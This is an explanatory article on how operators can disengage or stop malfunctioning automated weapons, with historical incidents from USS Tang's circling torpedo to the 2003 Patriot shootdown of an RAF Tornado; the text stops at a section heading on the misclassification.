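# Stopping automated weapons that malfunction: what operators could and could not do in past incidents

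## What it takes to stop a weapon that acts on its own

An automated weapon carries out some steps of an attack, such as finding a target, aiming or firing, without a person directing each one. Examples include homing torpedoes, air-defence missile batteries, ship guns that shoot at incoming missiles, and many drones. Armed forces have used the oldest of these since the Second World War. They sometimes malfunction. Under current military AI principles, people must be able to disengage such a weapon (break off what it is doing while it stays switched on) or deactivate it (switch off the weapon or the misbehaving function).

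Whether people can stop a weapon that acts on its own depends on who can intervene, by what means, and within how many seconds. For example, an air-defence battery may be about to fire at an airliner, or a gun on a ship's deck may start to turn towards the bridge.

### Who fires, and who has to object

Take a battery that guards an airfield. Its radar picks up an object 30 kilometres away, closing at 300 metres per second, so the crew have 100 seconds before it arrives. (The figures are invented for the example.)

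In manual mode, the crew judge what the object is, choose a missile and fire it. In semi-automatic mode, a computer classifies the object, ranks it against other threats and proposes an engagement, but an operator must authorise the shot. In automatic mode, the computer also fires unless an operator stops it. Drone Wars' *Meaning-less human control* (2021), a study of existing air-defence systems, describes a choice between manual and automatic operation as typical. The semi-automatic mode comes from Patriot, the American air-defence missile system, as described in *Patriot Wars* (2017) by Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system.

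Semi-automatic and automatic modes can use the same radar and software, but they differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is confused, slow, or looking at another screen, the system launches a missile in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

Automatic operation therefore changes the operator's job to supervisory control, which means watching a system that runs by itself and intervening when it errs. *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, an earlier U.S. Army field manual, states that the operator "can override any automatic engagement decision". Hawley accepts that operators have this control but argues that people are very poor at the monitoring that would tell them when to use it. He concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. UNIDIR, the United Nations institute for disarmament research, similarly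 suggests that human-machine teams would not be enough on their own to prevent unintended harm from autonomous weapons.

The person at the console may not have the authority to decide. The U.S. Army's 2020 field manual on air and missile defence (FM 3-01) distinguishes centralised control, in which a higher headquarters must authorise each engagement, from decentralised control, in which that headquarters monitors engagements and intervenes only when necessary. For short-range defence against rockets and small drones, the manual delegates engagements to the lowest level, because these "cannot wait for authorizations" through the chain of command. This saves seconds, but it also removes from the chain some of the people who might have objected.

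(The same manual uses "autonomous operations" for a unit that has lost all communication with its headquarters. The term has nothing to do with how much the machine does by itself, and a unit can be "autonomous" in this sense with its weapons in manual mode.)

### Four steps and a sum

Stopping a weapon takes four steps. Somebody notices that something is wrong, decides to intervene, and acts on a control; then the machine responds. The stop time is their sum:

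stop time = time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the machine to respond

Stopping the weapon prevents the harm only if the four steps together take less than the time between the first sign of the fault and the harm. One slow step can make the stop too late, even if the other three are quick.

Noticing a malfunction is hard because a person who supervises a reliable machine sees nothing wrong for days on end. A general who commanded the Army's air-defence centre described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect sustained high vigilance in such a job. Some faults also give no visible sign. If the computer has labelled a harmless object as a missile, the operator's screen shows a missile, just as it would if the label were right.

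Deciding takes time because stopping can also be dangerous. If the incoming missile is real, halting the engagement lets it through. To choose well, the operator needs to know what else is in the sky and how the computer classified the object. Hawley cites considerable evidence that people whose tasks have been automated are slower to detect an abnormal situation and to regain control of it. He describes their minute of panic as a scramble to rebuild their understanding of the situation.

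Acting should be the short step if the control is within reach and the operator hits the right one, but neither can be assumed. *Machine Failing*, a Texas National Security Review article about software in military accidents, reports that drones have crashed because buttons for different settings looked too much alike. It also cites Hawley recalling an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings.

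The machine itself may take a fraction of a second to respond to an electrical signal, or much longer if a heavy turret has to slow down or a command has to reach a vehicle many kilometres away.

For a gun, the sum converts directly into ammunition. If the first sign of trouble is the first shot, then

rounds fired before the stop = rate of fire × stop time

up to the number of rounds in the magazine. Say an operator needs 3 seconds to notice, 4 to decide and 1 to act, and the gun needs half a second to respond. The stop time is 8.5 seconds, and a gun that fires 10 rounds a second gets off 85 rounds. Cut the decision to zero, as a drill might ("if it fires, hit the switch"), and the figure is still 45. Training can bring the number down, but no human operator brings it to zero unless the fault shows before the first shot, for instance because the barrel starts to move the wrong way.

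Missiles work differently because the way to stop them changes at launch. Before launch, an operator can keep the missile on its rail by withholding something it needs to launch. After launch, somebody has to destroy the missile or turn it away in flight. If the same operator again takes 8.5 seconds to act, and a battery in automatic mode fires 8 seconds after it misclassifies an aircraft, the operator is half a second too late to prevent the launch. If the missile then flies for 20 seconds, the operator has 19.5 seconds left to destroy it, but can do so only if the missile can receive such a command.

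Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, raised roughly this worry about future weapons that choose their own targets. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) examined their potential for catastrophic accidents. In Gizmodo's account of the report, the controller of a semi-autonomous weapon that starts to fail just hits the kill switch, whereas an autonomous weapon might do damage before a human can intervene. The contrast is fair, but it slightly overstates how much a kill switch helps, because someone still has to notice the failure, decide to act and reach for the switch. That was true in the gun example above, even though the switch worked perfectly.

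### The means of stopping

In manual and semi-automatic mode, the easiest way to stop a weapon is not to authorise the shot, so the operator doesn't have to intervene before it fires. Commanders can do something similar for a whole area through what the U.S. Army calls weapons control status. Under the strictest status, "weapons hold", units may fire only in self-defence or on orders from the proper higher authority. The self-defence exception is broad in this context because a crew whose screen shows a missile coming at them will believe they are defending themselves, whether or not the missile exists.

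To stop a weapon that is already firing, or is about to fire by itself, someone has to give an order. American doctrine has several such orders, which differ mainly in what happens to missiles already in the air. The U.S. Army defines hold fire as "an emergency fire control order used to stop firing". It requires crews to keep missiles in flight from reaching the target if technically possible, and its main use is to protect friendly or neutral aircraft. Cease fire stops the firing sequence against a target but lets missiles in flight continue. Commanders normally use it to keep two weapons from engaging the same object. A third order, engage hold, exists only for Patriot and THAAD, two American missile-defence systems.

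| Order | New shots at the target | Missiles already in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Stop | Crews destroy them or prevent the intercept, where possible |
| Cease fire | Stop; crews may keep tracking | Continue to the target |
| Engage hold | System in automatic mode may not engage this target by itself | Continue to the target |

So a commander who has just recognised an airliner and calls "cease fire" has used the wrong words, and the missile flies on.

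The vocabulary is not fully settled. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), the list of standard radio words that the American services share, defines "hold fire" as an order to stop firing and destroy missiles in flight. It omits the Army's proviso that this be technically possible, although a missile without a self-destruct charge still can't carry out the order. The list also notes that NATO defines "hold fire" differently, which could cause confusion among allies operating in the same airspace. The inconsistency is worse for "abort", which means breaking off an attack before weapons release in the ALSSA list, while Hawley uses it for stopping a missile in mid-flight.

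Engage hold comes closest to disengaging in the strict sense, because it puts one target off limits while the rest of the system stays on. The Army mainly uses it to avoid wasting a second missile on an object that a first is already chasing. Like the other safety measures, it helps only if a person doubts the target before the system fires.

When the order to stop a weapon comes from a headquarters, someone there has to notice the problem, decide to stop the weapon, and send the order. Someone at the weapon then has to receive it and press a button, so some of the four steps happen twice. A unit that has lost its communications can't receive the order.

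A crew can also act on the machine directly by changing its mode, for example from automatic to semi-automatic, or by putting the launchers into a state in which they cannot fire. This prevents further shots but does not affect any already fired. Cutting the power can stop a gun whose controls no longer respond, as long as a person can reach the switch and the gun has no stored energy to keep it moving. Crews know that either measure may leave the unit undefended during an attack.

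An interlock is a device that blocks a dangerous movement or shot without any human action. The simplest is a metal end-stop that keeps a gun from turning past a certain angle. Because nobody has to notice the danger, decide what to do and act, the only delay is the mechanical response, so an interlock can work when even the fastest operator would be too slow. However, an engineer must have foreseen the danger. An end-stop protects only people outside the arc through which the gun is allowed to turn.

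After launch, the remaining ways to stop a weapon are flight termination and shooting it down. Flight termination destroys or grounds a missile or drone, either by a separate command, which needs a working radio link, or through an on-board device, which needs a rule for when to trigger. Like an interlock, the device therefore depends on its designers anticipating the failure. Shooting the weapon down is the last resort, because it requires another weapon that is in range, loaded and free to fire, and the falling wreckage can endanger people or property.

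### Broken machines, wrong labels and mistaken crews

Which of these means will work depends on what has gone wrong.

Sometimes a weapon malfunctions because a part jams, a steering mechanism sticks or a radio fails. The people nearby usually realize quickly that something is wrong, but the fault may also have disabled the normal controls, and a stop command that passes through the broken part may never arrive. They need a way to stop the weapon that doesn't depend on that part, such as a power switch on a separate circuit, an end-stop, a destruct charge with its own receiver or, in the worst case, another gun.

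An automated weapon can misclassify a target even when every part works. Under the U.S. Army's manual, one of the conditions that allow a unit to declare an aircraft hostile is its failure to give an appropriate friendly identification code, the automatic radio reply that shows which side an aircraft is on. A friendly aircraft with a dead transmitter meets that condition, even if the weapon has no defect. Hawley calls such classification software "brittle", meaning that it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The crew could still prevent the shot by withholding consent or calling hold fire, but they have no reason to doubt the screen, and adding an emergency switch would not give them one.

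Sometimes the system's data is correct and the crew misreads it. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system had correctly tracked the aircraft as climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain took it for an attacking fighter. A better off switch would not have prevented this, because the crew intended to fire. Only someone who did not share their mistake could have stopped the shot, such as a headquarters with its own radar picture and the authority to overrule the ship.

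Machine error and crew error can't always be cleanly separated. *Meaning-less Human Control* discusses the Vincennes as a case of human-machine interaction, and *Machine Failing* argues that the way contractors and procurement officials developed the software set its users up to fail. That seems a reasonable criticism of blaming only the crew. It matters less for stopping a weapon, because an operator who is misled by a confusing display or reads it carelessly sees no reason to intervene in either case.

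The incidents below, from 1944 to 2026, involve weapons that broke or acted on a wrong classification. They include crew error where it is hard to separate from one of those failures. Weapons that failed to act are a different subject, even when the results were worse, because being able to stop a weapon would not have helped. In 1991, for example, a timing error in Patriot's software let an Iraqi Scud missile through to a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, where it killed 28 American soldiers.

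## Runaway torpedoes, drones, missiles and ship guns, 1944 to 1996

### USS Tang and the torpedo that came back

On the night of 24 October 1944 the American submarine USS Tang was surfaced in the Formosa Strait, between Taiwan and the Chinese coast, with two torpedoes left. Its captain, Commander Richard O'Kane, wanted to sink a Japanese transport he had crippled earlier that night. He fired one torpedo, saw its wake run straight towards the target, and fired the other. The second torpedo turned sharply left as soon as it left the tube and kept turning. About twenty seconds later it hit the Tang near the stern.

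The Navy's Bureau of Ships reconstructed the loss in *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, a chapter of its *Submarine Report* (1949) on wartime damage to submarines. The weapon was a Mark 18, an electric torpedo whose warhead held 570 pounds of explosive. A gyroscope kept it on a set course. It had no homing system, and the crew had no wire or radio link to it after launch. Before the attack, the crew had spent about an hour on the last two torpedoes. They pulled them partway out of the tubes, inspected the gyroscopes and saw that the steering mechanism moved freely. The bureau blamed a malfunction but didn't name the part that failed, and the explosion had destroyed the evidence.

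The men on the bridge noticed the fault almost immediately, because the wake glowed in the dark water and they could follow the torpedo through half of its circle. The crew could do nothing to the torpedo itself, so they tried to move the submarine out of its way. The Tang went to emergency speed almost at once and began a fishtail manoeuvre, swinging from side to side.

The Tang's crew had very little chance of avoiding the torpedo. The submarine was 95 metres long, and at its speed of about 6 knots it covered some 60 metres in twenty seconds. At twice that speed it would have covered about 125 metres, but a vessel of 1,500 tons cannot double its speed instantly. The bureau concluded that the manoeuvre only made the torpedo strike farther aft. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tang (SS 306)*, the Navy's official account of the loss, also states that the torpedo hit the stern instead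 of the middle of the boat.

The Mark 18 had one safeguard. Its exploder, the mechanism that sets off the warhead, was armed by a small propeller that turned as the torpedo moved through the water. Arming took about 200 yards, or about 12 seconds. A torpedo that came back sooner would have hit the hull without exploding, but this one came back about eight seconds after its exploder had armed.

Nine of the 87 men on the Navy's crew list survived, including O'Kane. He wrote his account from memory after about a year in Japanese captivity, so the twenty seconds is an estimate. The bureau also had evidence that a circling torpedo had sunk another American submarine, USS Tullibee, seven months earlier.

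### Torpedoes that disarm themselves

When the bureau published its report, Navy ordnance engineers were developing a device to prevent more such losses. *A Brief History of US Navy Torpedo Development* mentions an earlier anti-circular-run device in its account of exploders from around the First World War. That device disabled the exploder if the torpedo turned 110 degrees from its original course. Designers later moved this function into the gyroscope that steers the torpedo, and most gyroscope-steered torpedoes came to have it.

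If the Tang's last torpedo turned at a steady rate and closed its circle in twenty seconds, it passed 110 degrees after about six. A working device of this kind would have made it harmless at that point, some fourteen seconds before it hit, without anyone on the bridge having to act. The crew might have felt a heavy blow against the hull, but not an explosion.

The limit had to be fairly wide because some turns were intentional. From about 1910, American torpedoes could turn onto a preset course after launch, so the captain did not have to point the whole ship at the target. A device that tripped at 20 degrees would have disarmed many good shots. The device also worked only during the first part of the run, so a torpedo that ran straight for a while and then came back would still have been armed.

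Homing torpedoes made the problem harder because they are supposed to turn, and the sound they steer by also comes from their own side's ships. The American Mark 24, which aircraft dropped on German submarines from May 1943, had four underwater microphones around its middle. Its circuits compared the sound on the left with the right, and above with below, and steered towards the louder side, but this comparison could not distinguish a German submarine from a British aircraft carrier.

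Designers limited where homing torpedoes could attack. The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* describes a "ceiling switch" on air-dropped torpedoes that protected ships on the surface by disabling homing above a preset depth, for example 40 feet. The Mark 27, which submarines fired at the escort ships hunting them, had a "floor switch" to keep it from diving back towards the submarine that launched it. Some torpedoes also had to run straight for a set distance before they began to search, and some had devices to prevent circular runs.

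These are interlocks, like the end-stop on a gun. An interlock that kept a Mark 24 from attacking ships on the surface also kept it from attacking a surfaced German submarine. Allied aircraft did not drop homing torpedoes when they hunted submarines together with surface ships, which suggests that the interlocks didn't always work or that the Allies didn't trust them to. According to the Naval Submarine League, a homing torpedo nevertheless chased the British escort carrier HMS Biter.

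After the war, the Navy required that the Mark 35, a torpedo for both ships and submarines, let the crew set upper and lower depth limits for its search. It also required an anti-circular feature, because torpedoes had occasionally turned back on the launching vessel during the war "with disastrous results", according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons.

### The drone over Los Angeles

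When a torpedo turns back on the vessel that fired it, the crew has only seconds to react. Two pilotless American aircraft went astray in 1956, and both times the people on the ground had much longer.

The first drone took off on 16 August from Point Mugu, a naval air station on the coast northwest of Los Angeles. It was an F6F-5K, a propeller-driven Second World War Hellcat fighter that the Navy had converted into a radio-controlled target. Ground controllers were to fly it by radio until it was airborne, when a "mother plane" would take over, according to the local site Cougar News. The Hellcat left the runway at 11:34 a.m. According to The X-Hunters' *The Battle of Palmdale*, it soon stopped responding to radio commands. It had been heading towards empty ocean, but it climbed and turned southeast, towards Los Angeles.

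Radio control had failed, and the controllers had no other way to bring the aircraft down, so it had to be shot down. The Air Force sent two F-89D Scorpions, jet interceptors built to destroy bombers, from nearby Oxnard Air Force Base. The jets were much faster than the Hellcat, which was unarmed, painted bright red and not being steered to evade them.

The two Scorpions fired all their rockets at the drone and missed every time. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’* gives the total as more than 200. War History Online's *The Battle of Palmdale Where the U.S. Military was Embarrassed* gives 208, which matches a full load of two pods of 52 unguided rockets on each jet. The crews were relying on a new computerised fire-control system to aim at the drone and fire the rockets at the right moment. In the usual account of the chase, its automatic mode failed to fire them, and the crews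 then had to aim by eye without proper gunsights.

The Hellcat eventually ran out of fuel and crashed in thinly populated desert near Palmdale. The rockets fired at it did most of the harm, damaging property and starting fires that burned more than 1,000 acres. Each salvo that missed added to the danger. With hindsight, the Air Force would have done better to leave the drone alone, but nobody could have known that while it was flying near a city of two million people, where a crash might have been much worse than a brush fire.

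### The Snark that ignored its destruct command

The second runaway had equipment on board for destroying it. It was a Snark, a 48,000-pound jet-powered cruise missile that the Air Force was developing to carry a nuclear warhead between continents. Tests had gone so badly that workers called the sea off Cape Canaveral "Snark-infested waters". On 5 December 1956 the Air Force launched one from Florida to test its guidance system. It was supposed to fly to the area around Puerto Rico and return.

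*The Day They Lost the Snark* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2004) reports that radars showed the missile drifting to the right of its path by eight miles for every hundred it flew. It then stopped responding to commands to correct its course. By the time it reached Mayaguana Island in the Bahamas, the controllers were certain that something was wrong, and they told the safety officer at the test range's tracking station there to end the flight. He sent the destruct signal, but the Snark kept flying.

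Stations farther along the island chain, on Grand Turk, Puerto Rico and St Lucia, all found the missile on radar, but their commands had no effect either. The missile test centre asked for fighters from Ramey Air Force Base in Puerto Rico, but by the time they were airborne the Snark was too far away to catch. Officials warned the State Department that it might come down anywhere south of Puerto Rico.

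St Lucia was the last station with a chance to destroy the Snark. Its staff later told a visitor that four of them had marched round the safety console in a kind of conga line, each trying the destruct signals as he passed, though the story may be exaggerated. The missile was last seen off Venezuela, heading for Brazil. The magazine estimates its maximum range at about 2,450 miles. At about 550 miles an hour, it could have stayed in the air for roughly four and a half hours.

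The controllers had plenty of time to stop the missile. They noticed the drift, decided to destroy the missile and tried repeatedly, but it never responded.

The Air Force's analysis traced the failure to the missile's electrical supply. The destruct system had an emergency battery in case the main supply failed, but it could switch to the battery only while the main supply stayed above a minimum voltage, and the voltage had fallen below that. The range had several stations, each with its own people and transmitter, but this redundancy did not help because all their commands relied on the same destruct system inside the missile.

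An alternative is a device that destroys the missile when it loses power or radio contact with the ground. It would probably have ended this flight near the Bahamas. But it would also destroy a working missile after a brief electrical fault or a momentary loss of contact, which is a serious drawback in a weapon that has to cross an ocean.

### How Phalanx fires, and how its crew can halt it

Ship guns produced a different kind of accident. Their controls worked, but events moved too fast for people to use them.

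Many American and allied warships carry Phalanx as their last defence against anti-ship missiles. It combines a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun, two radars and a computer in one mount. Phalanx is effective to about 1,500 metres, and a missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers about 300 metres a second, so the gun has about five seconds in which it is likely to hit the missile.

In automatic mode, the system carries out the whole engagement without a human firing the gun. The search radar detects an object, and the computer works out its speed and course. It then checks whether the object is approaching, is moving at a speed typical of a threat and could hit the ship. If the object meets these criteria, the tracking radar takes over, the mount turns and the gun fires. The radar then tracks both the target and the bullets, and the computer measures the gap between them and corrects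 the aim. When the target no longer meets the criteria, the gun stops firing and the system resumes searching.

Phalanx selects targets by how they move, and none of these checks establishes whether a target is friendly. The system does not request an aircraft's friendly identification code, an exchange known as identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft on the wrong course, or wreckage falling towards the ship, can meet the same criteria as a missile.

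The surest way to stop Phalanx is to keep it out of automatic mode. In the mode the Navy calls manual, Phalanx still searches and tracks, but an operator has to press a button before it fires. The Navy's term is a little misleading, since this mode corresponds to semi-automatic mode on Patriot. In standby, Phalanx does not engage at all. The crew can change the mode from a panel near the gun or from another in the ship's combat information centre, where officers direct a battle.

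Once the gun is in automatic mode, the operator can prevent further shots by using a hold-fire switch, changing the mode or cutting the power. A hold fire order also covers missiles already in flight, but the gun has no equivalent because its bullets cannot be recalled.

An operator has very little time to stop a Phalanx gun that fires by mistake. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* gives the rate of fire of the early versions as 3,000 rounds a minute, or 50 a second. If an operator took two seconds to notice, decide and reach the switch, the gun would fire 100 rounds. Phalanx fires in bursts, and a burst can be over in that time. The early mounts held a little under 1,000 rounds, so continuous fire would have emptied them in about twenty seconds.

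Phalanx also has cut-outs, interlocks that prevent it from firing in directions where it would hit its own ship's masts or superstructure. They work because the ship's structure doesn't move relative to the gun, so fixed cut-outs can't allow for other ships, which do move.

### USS Stark, and the cost of leaving it off

Because there is so little chance to correct an error, a captain might reasonably keep Phalanx out of automatic mode until an attack seems likely. The attack on USS Stark shows the risk of waiting.

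On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the Stark, an American frigate in the Persian Gulf. Iraq was at war with Iran, not with the United States, and later called the attack a mistake. Both missiles hit and 37 sailors died. The ship's Phalanx was not in automatic mode, and it never fired.

The crew had been watching the aircraft on radar but did not expect it to attack, because it was one of many Iraqi aircraft that flew over the Gulf. A lookout recognised the first missile only seconds before it struck. By then the ship needed a weapon in automatic mode, which is designed to fire without waiting for anyone to understand the situation.

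Automatic mode might not have saved the ship. On frigates of this class, Phalanx sits on the hangar roof towards the stern, where the superstructure blocks part of its forward view. The missiles came from ahead and to the left, close to that blind area. In the mode it was in, the gun had no chance of stopping them, but automatic mode would have given it one.

The captain also had reason to be cautious, because the Gulf was full of neutral ships and civilian aircraft, and a gun that cannot distinguish friend from foe endangers them all. Accidents over the next nine years showed that this danger was real, even among ships that were cooperating closely.

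### USS El Paso and USS Iwo Jima, 1989

On 11 October 1989 two American amphibious ships, the El Paso and the Iwo Jima, were on a routine gunnery exercise in the Atlantic, about 80 miles southeast of Norfolk, Virginia. The El Paso's Phalanx was shooting at a target drone. Rounds from the gun hit the Iwo Jima, killing its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor.

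In the usual account, Phalanx had already hit the drone. As the wreckage fell towards the sea, the gun fired at it again, and this time the Iwo Jima was in the line of fire. If so, no part of the gun had broken. A falling drone that is still coming closer can meet the criteria for a threat, and the gun had no information about what was behind the drone.

Accounts of the accident do not mention anyone trying to halt the gun. The second burst was the first sign of trouble, and once it had begun there was hardly time to stop it. The crew did have one earlier opportunity, briefly, between the first hit and the second engagement. An operator with orders to press hold fire as soon as the drone broke up might have been quick enough. That drill would have to be set in advance, because an operator who has just seen a successful hit has no particular reason to think the gun is about to become dangerous.

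### USS Jarrett and USS Missouri, 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces on the coast of Kuwait fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles at the battleship USS Missouri. The frigate USS Jarrett was two or three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode. That setting was easy to justify after the attack on the USS Stark.

The Missouri fired chaff, a cloud of metallised strips that reflects radar to draw missiles away from the ship. The Jarrett's Phalanx locked on to the chaff instead of a missile and fired a burst, and four rounds hit the Missouri. The Pentagon's account records no injuries.

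The system was working, but it misclassified chaff as a target because two defences interfered with each other. Chaff is meant to give an incoming missile's radar a false target, and here it gave one to an allied ship's radar.

Nobody is known to have tried to stop the gun, and it is hard to see how anybody could have, because the burst was brief and ended by itself. More importantly, the operators had every reason to think the gun was working properly, since they knew an attack was under way and had their Phalanx in automatic mode because of it. Pressing hold fire would have meant switching off the ship's last defence on a hunch. The threat was real, and a British destroyer, HMS Gloucester, shot down one of the Silkworms.

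The Jarrett's crew could have prevented the shots only by deciding beforehand that the gun should not fire toward the Missouri. This would have left a gap in the Jarrett's own defences on that side.

### The Yugiri and the A-6, 1996

On 4 June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was taking part in RIMPAC, a large multinational naval exercise, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. The sky was clear and the ship was not under attack. An American A-6E Intruder, a two-seat strike aircraft, was towing a target past the ship so that the crew could practise firing Phalanx with live ammunition. The crew were supposed to identify the jet first and then find and shoot the target behind it, but they shot the jet instead.

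The engines caught fire, the hydraulics failed and the aircraft began to spin. Both men ejected, and a boat from the Yugiri picked them up within minutes. One needed surgery for cuts to his face, and the other had only grazes.

Officials disagreed about how far the target was behind the aircraft, and therefore how long the crew had to tell the two apart. American officials put the distance at about 2.5 miles, but a Japanese defence official told Reuters that the cable was only 100 metres long. The A-6 was flying at 340 knots, or about 175 metres a second, so the target followed about 23 seconds after the jet by the American figure and little more than half a second after it by the Japanese one. A gap of 23 seconds is ample time to let the jet pass and then engage the target, but if the gap was only half a second, the exercise was hardly safe with a gun that selects its own targets.

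Officials first suspected a mechanical fault in Phalanx, but The War Zone reports that investigators settled on human error. According to later accounts, the ship's gunnery officer gave the order to fire before the A-6 had flown out of the gun's range. If so, a person authorised Phalanx to engage the target, but the gun did not distinguish the target from the aircraft in front of it and locked on to the aircraft.

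The War Zone mentions no attempt to halt the gun, and the engines caught fire so quickly that an attempt would probably have come too late. The time to stop it was before the order, while the jet was still approaching. The gun could have stayed in a mode that tracked without firing. The exercise did not require anyone to hurry, so an officer could also have waited for a lookout to confirm that the aircraft had passed.

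### What designers and navies changed

The Snark received the most direct repair. After a voltage drop disabled the destruct system and let one missile escape, the makers gave later missiles a second power bus, a separate electrical supply line, so that the system would still work if one bus lost voltage. A second bus would not have helped if the receiver had broken, which would also have kept the missile from responding to the stations' commands.

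The runaway Hellcat led to no such obvious fix. The Air Force was already introducing interceptors with guided missiles, which were more likely to hit a single aircraft than salvos of unguided rockets were. It would have done so even without the embarrassment over Palmdale, because its real concern was Soviet bombers.

After the attack on the USS Stark, the Navy revised its rules of engagement to make it clearer that captains could act against an aircraft that appeared to threaten the ship, without waiting for it to shoot. This reduced the risk of another attack like the one on the Stark, but increased the risk that a ship would fire on an aircraft that posed no threat. Less than fourteen months after the Stark was hit, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The new rules did not cause the crew to misread their data, but they were part of a climate in which waiting had come to seem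 more dangerous than firing.

After the Yugiri accident, Japan temporarily banned live ammunition in exercises, a blunt measure that was effective while it lasted. The accident between the El Paso and the Iwo Jima suggested a narrower rule for exercises, which is to keep other ships out of every direction in which the gun might fire, including where wreckage might fall.

Phalanx later received infrared and television-type cameras that look along the line of the barrels. They made it more useful against boats and other surface targets, and The War Zone notes that they also let the crew see what the gun is pointing at. On the Yugiri, in clear weather and with time to look, the picture might well have saved the A-6. It would have helped the Missouri much less, because in automatic mode the gun fires without anyone checking the camera, and with a missile five seconds away there isn't time to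 hold fire for a check.

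## The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado, March 2003

In March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both men aboard. The crew had about a minute to catch the mistake, compared with a few seconds for a Phalanx crew. The inquiries found no fault in the radar or the missile. The crew could have prevented the launch by doing nothing, but their screen showed the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the Army had taught them to trust the system and fire early.

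### What a Patriot crew can stop

A typical Patriot battery has a radar, an engagement control station, several launchers, and vehicles for power and support, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. The radar finds and follows objects, which crews call tracks, and a computer classifies each one. The crew sit in the control station. They include a tactical control officer, who identifies tracks and decides whether to engage, and an assistant, who supplies information about the tracks and fires the missile, according to course material from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004).

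A battalion headquarters above the battery coordinates several control stations. It uses a data link to send each battery the current codes for IFF (the friend-or-foe radio check) and identifications from other radars. An Air Force authority normally gives permission to engage, but in 2003 a battery could fire in self-defence without anyone's permission.

Before launch, the crew can withhold authorisation or halt the engagement, depending on the mode. After launch, the operator can still abort the missile in flight, according to Hawley's diagram of the decision cycle, but he doesn't explain how the abort works or how long it takes. At least some Patriot missiles can destroy themselves. The Los Angeles Times (2003) described an engagement in the same war in which a missile malfunctioned and blew itself up in midair, as designed. But that missile reacted to its own fault, so the episode doesn't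 show how quickly a missile responds to an operator.

### An automatic mode from another weapon

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told Hawley that the company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone had given Safeguard the go-ahead, its computer ran most of the battle automatically.

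That was a reasonable design for a nuclear war, because an object falling from space towards an American missile field was very probably a warhead, and hesitating was far worse than wasting an interceptor. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace it shares with friendly jets and airliners, so its computer has many more chances to misidentify an aircraft, and a mistake can kill people on its own side.

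Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode has few "decision leverage points", places where an operator can influence the computer's reasoning during an engagement. The operator can let the system run or stop it, with little in between. Engage hold, which covers a single target, is one of the exceptions in current doctrine.

When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. Its attitude changed with the Gulf War of 1991, when crews used the system against Iraqi ballistic missiles, because those engagements are too fast and complicated for a person to authorise each step. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, caused by the system misclassifying tracks in automatic mode, but the Army trusted the mode more after the war than before. He warned against this in an unpublished paper in 1992, without effect, so he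 has some stake in being proved right.

### The loss of ZG710

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry. Tornado ZG710 was the second of two aircraft returning to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait, after a mission over Iraq. The crew had run their checks on the way back, including the position of the IFF switches, and the pilot had just begun to descend.

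The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. When their radar picked up the Tornado, the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar transmissions, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming directly towards them. The battery sent an IFF challenge and received no reply. The track now met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and the crew fired. At 2348 GMT on 22 March (0248 on 23 March local time), the missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, instantly killing both men aboard. Neither had started to eject.

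A Patriot crew has good reason to fear anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar, because a battery can't fight without its radar. Three days later, an American F-16 pilot found that a ground radar was targeting him. He fired an anti-radiation missile at it and disabled what turned out to be another Patriot battery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*.

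The same article reported an early suspicion that Patriot's automated engagement mode was to blame for the friendly-fire incidents, but the British account of the Tornado fits semi-automatic mode much better. The account does not name the battery's mode, but it describes the crew deciding whether to engage and then launching the missile. The Board also considered what would have happened if they had delayed firing, whereas in automatic mode the system would have fired without them. If the battery was in semi-automatic mode, the crew only had to withhold fire to prevent the launch, and did not have to find a switch or act before the system did.

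The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that they had slightly less than a minute while monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft. All three figures could be right if the crew spent part of the three minutes challenging the track again before they had to decide.

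The descent offers a rough check on the longer figure. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that the object approached from 23,000 feet, so it lost about 5,000 feet before the missile hit. Over three minutes, that is about 1,700 feet a minute, which is gentle for a fast jet and strange for a missile. Over 80 seconds (a minute to decide plus some flight time for the interceptor), it is about 3,800 feet a minute. The shorter time therefore looks somewhat more plausible, but this depends on a newspaper's round number.

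### How the computer came to the wrong label

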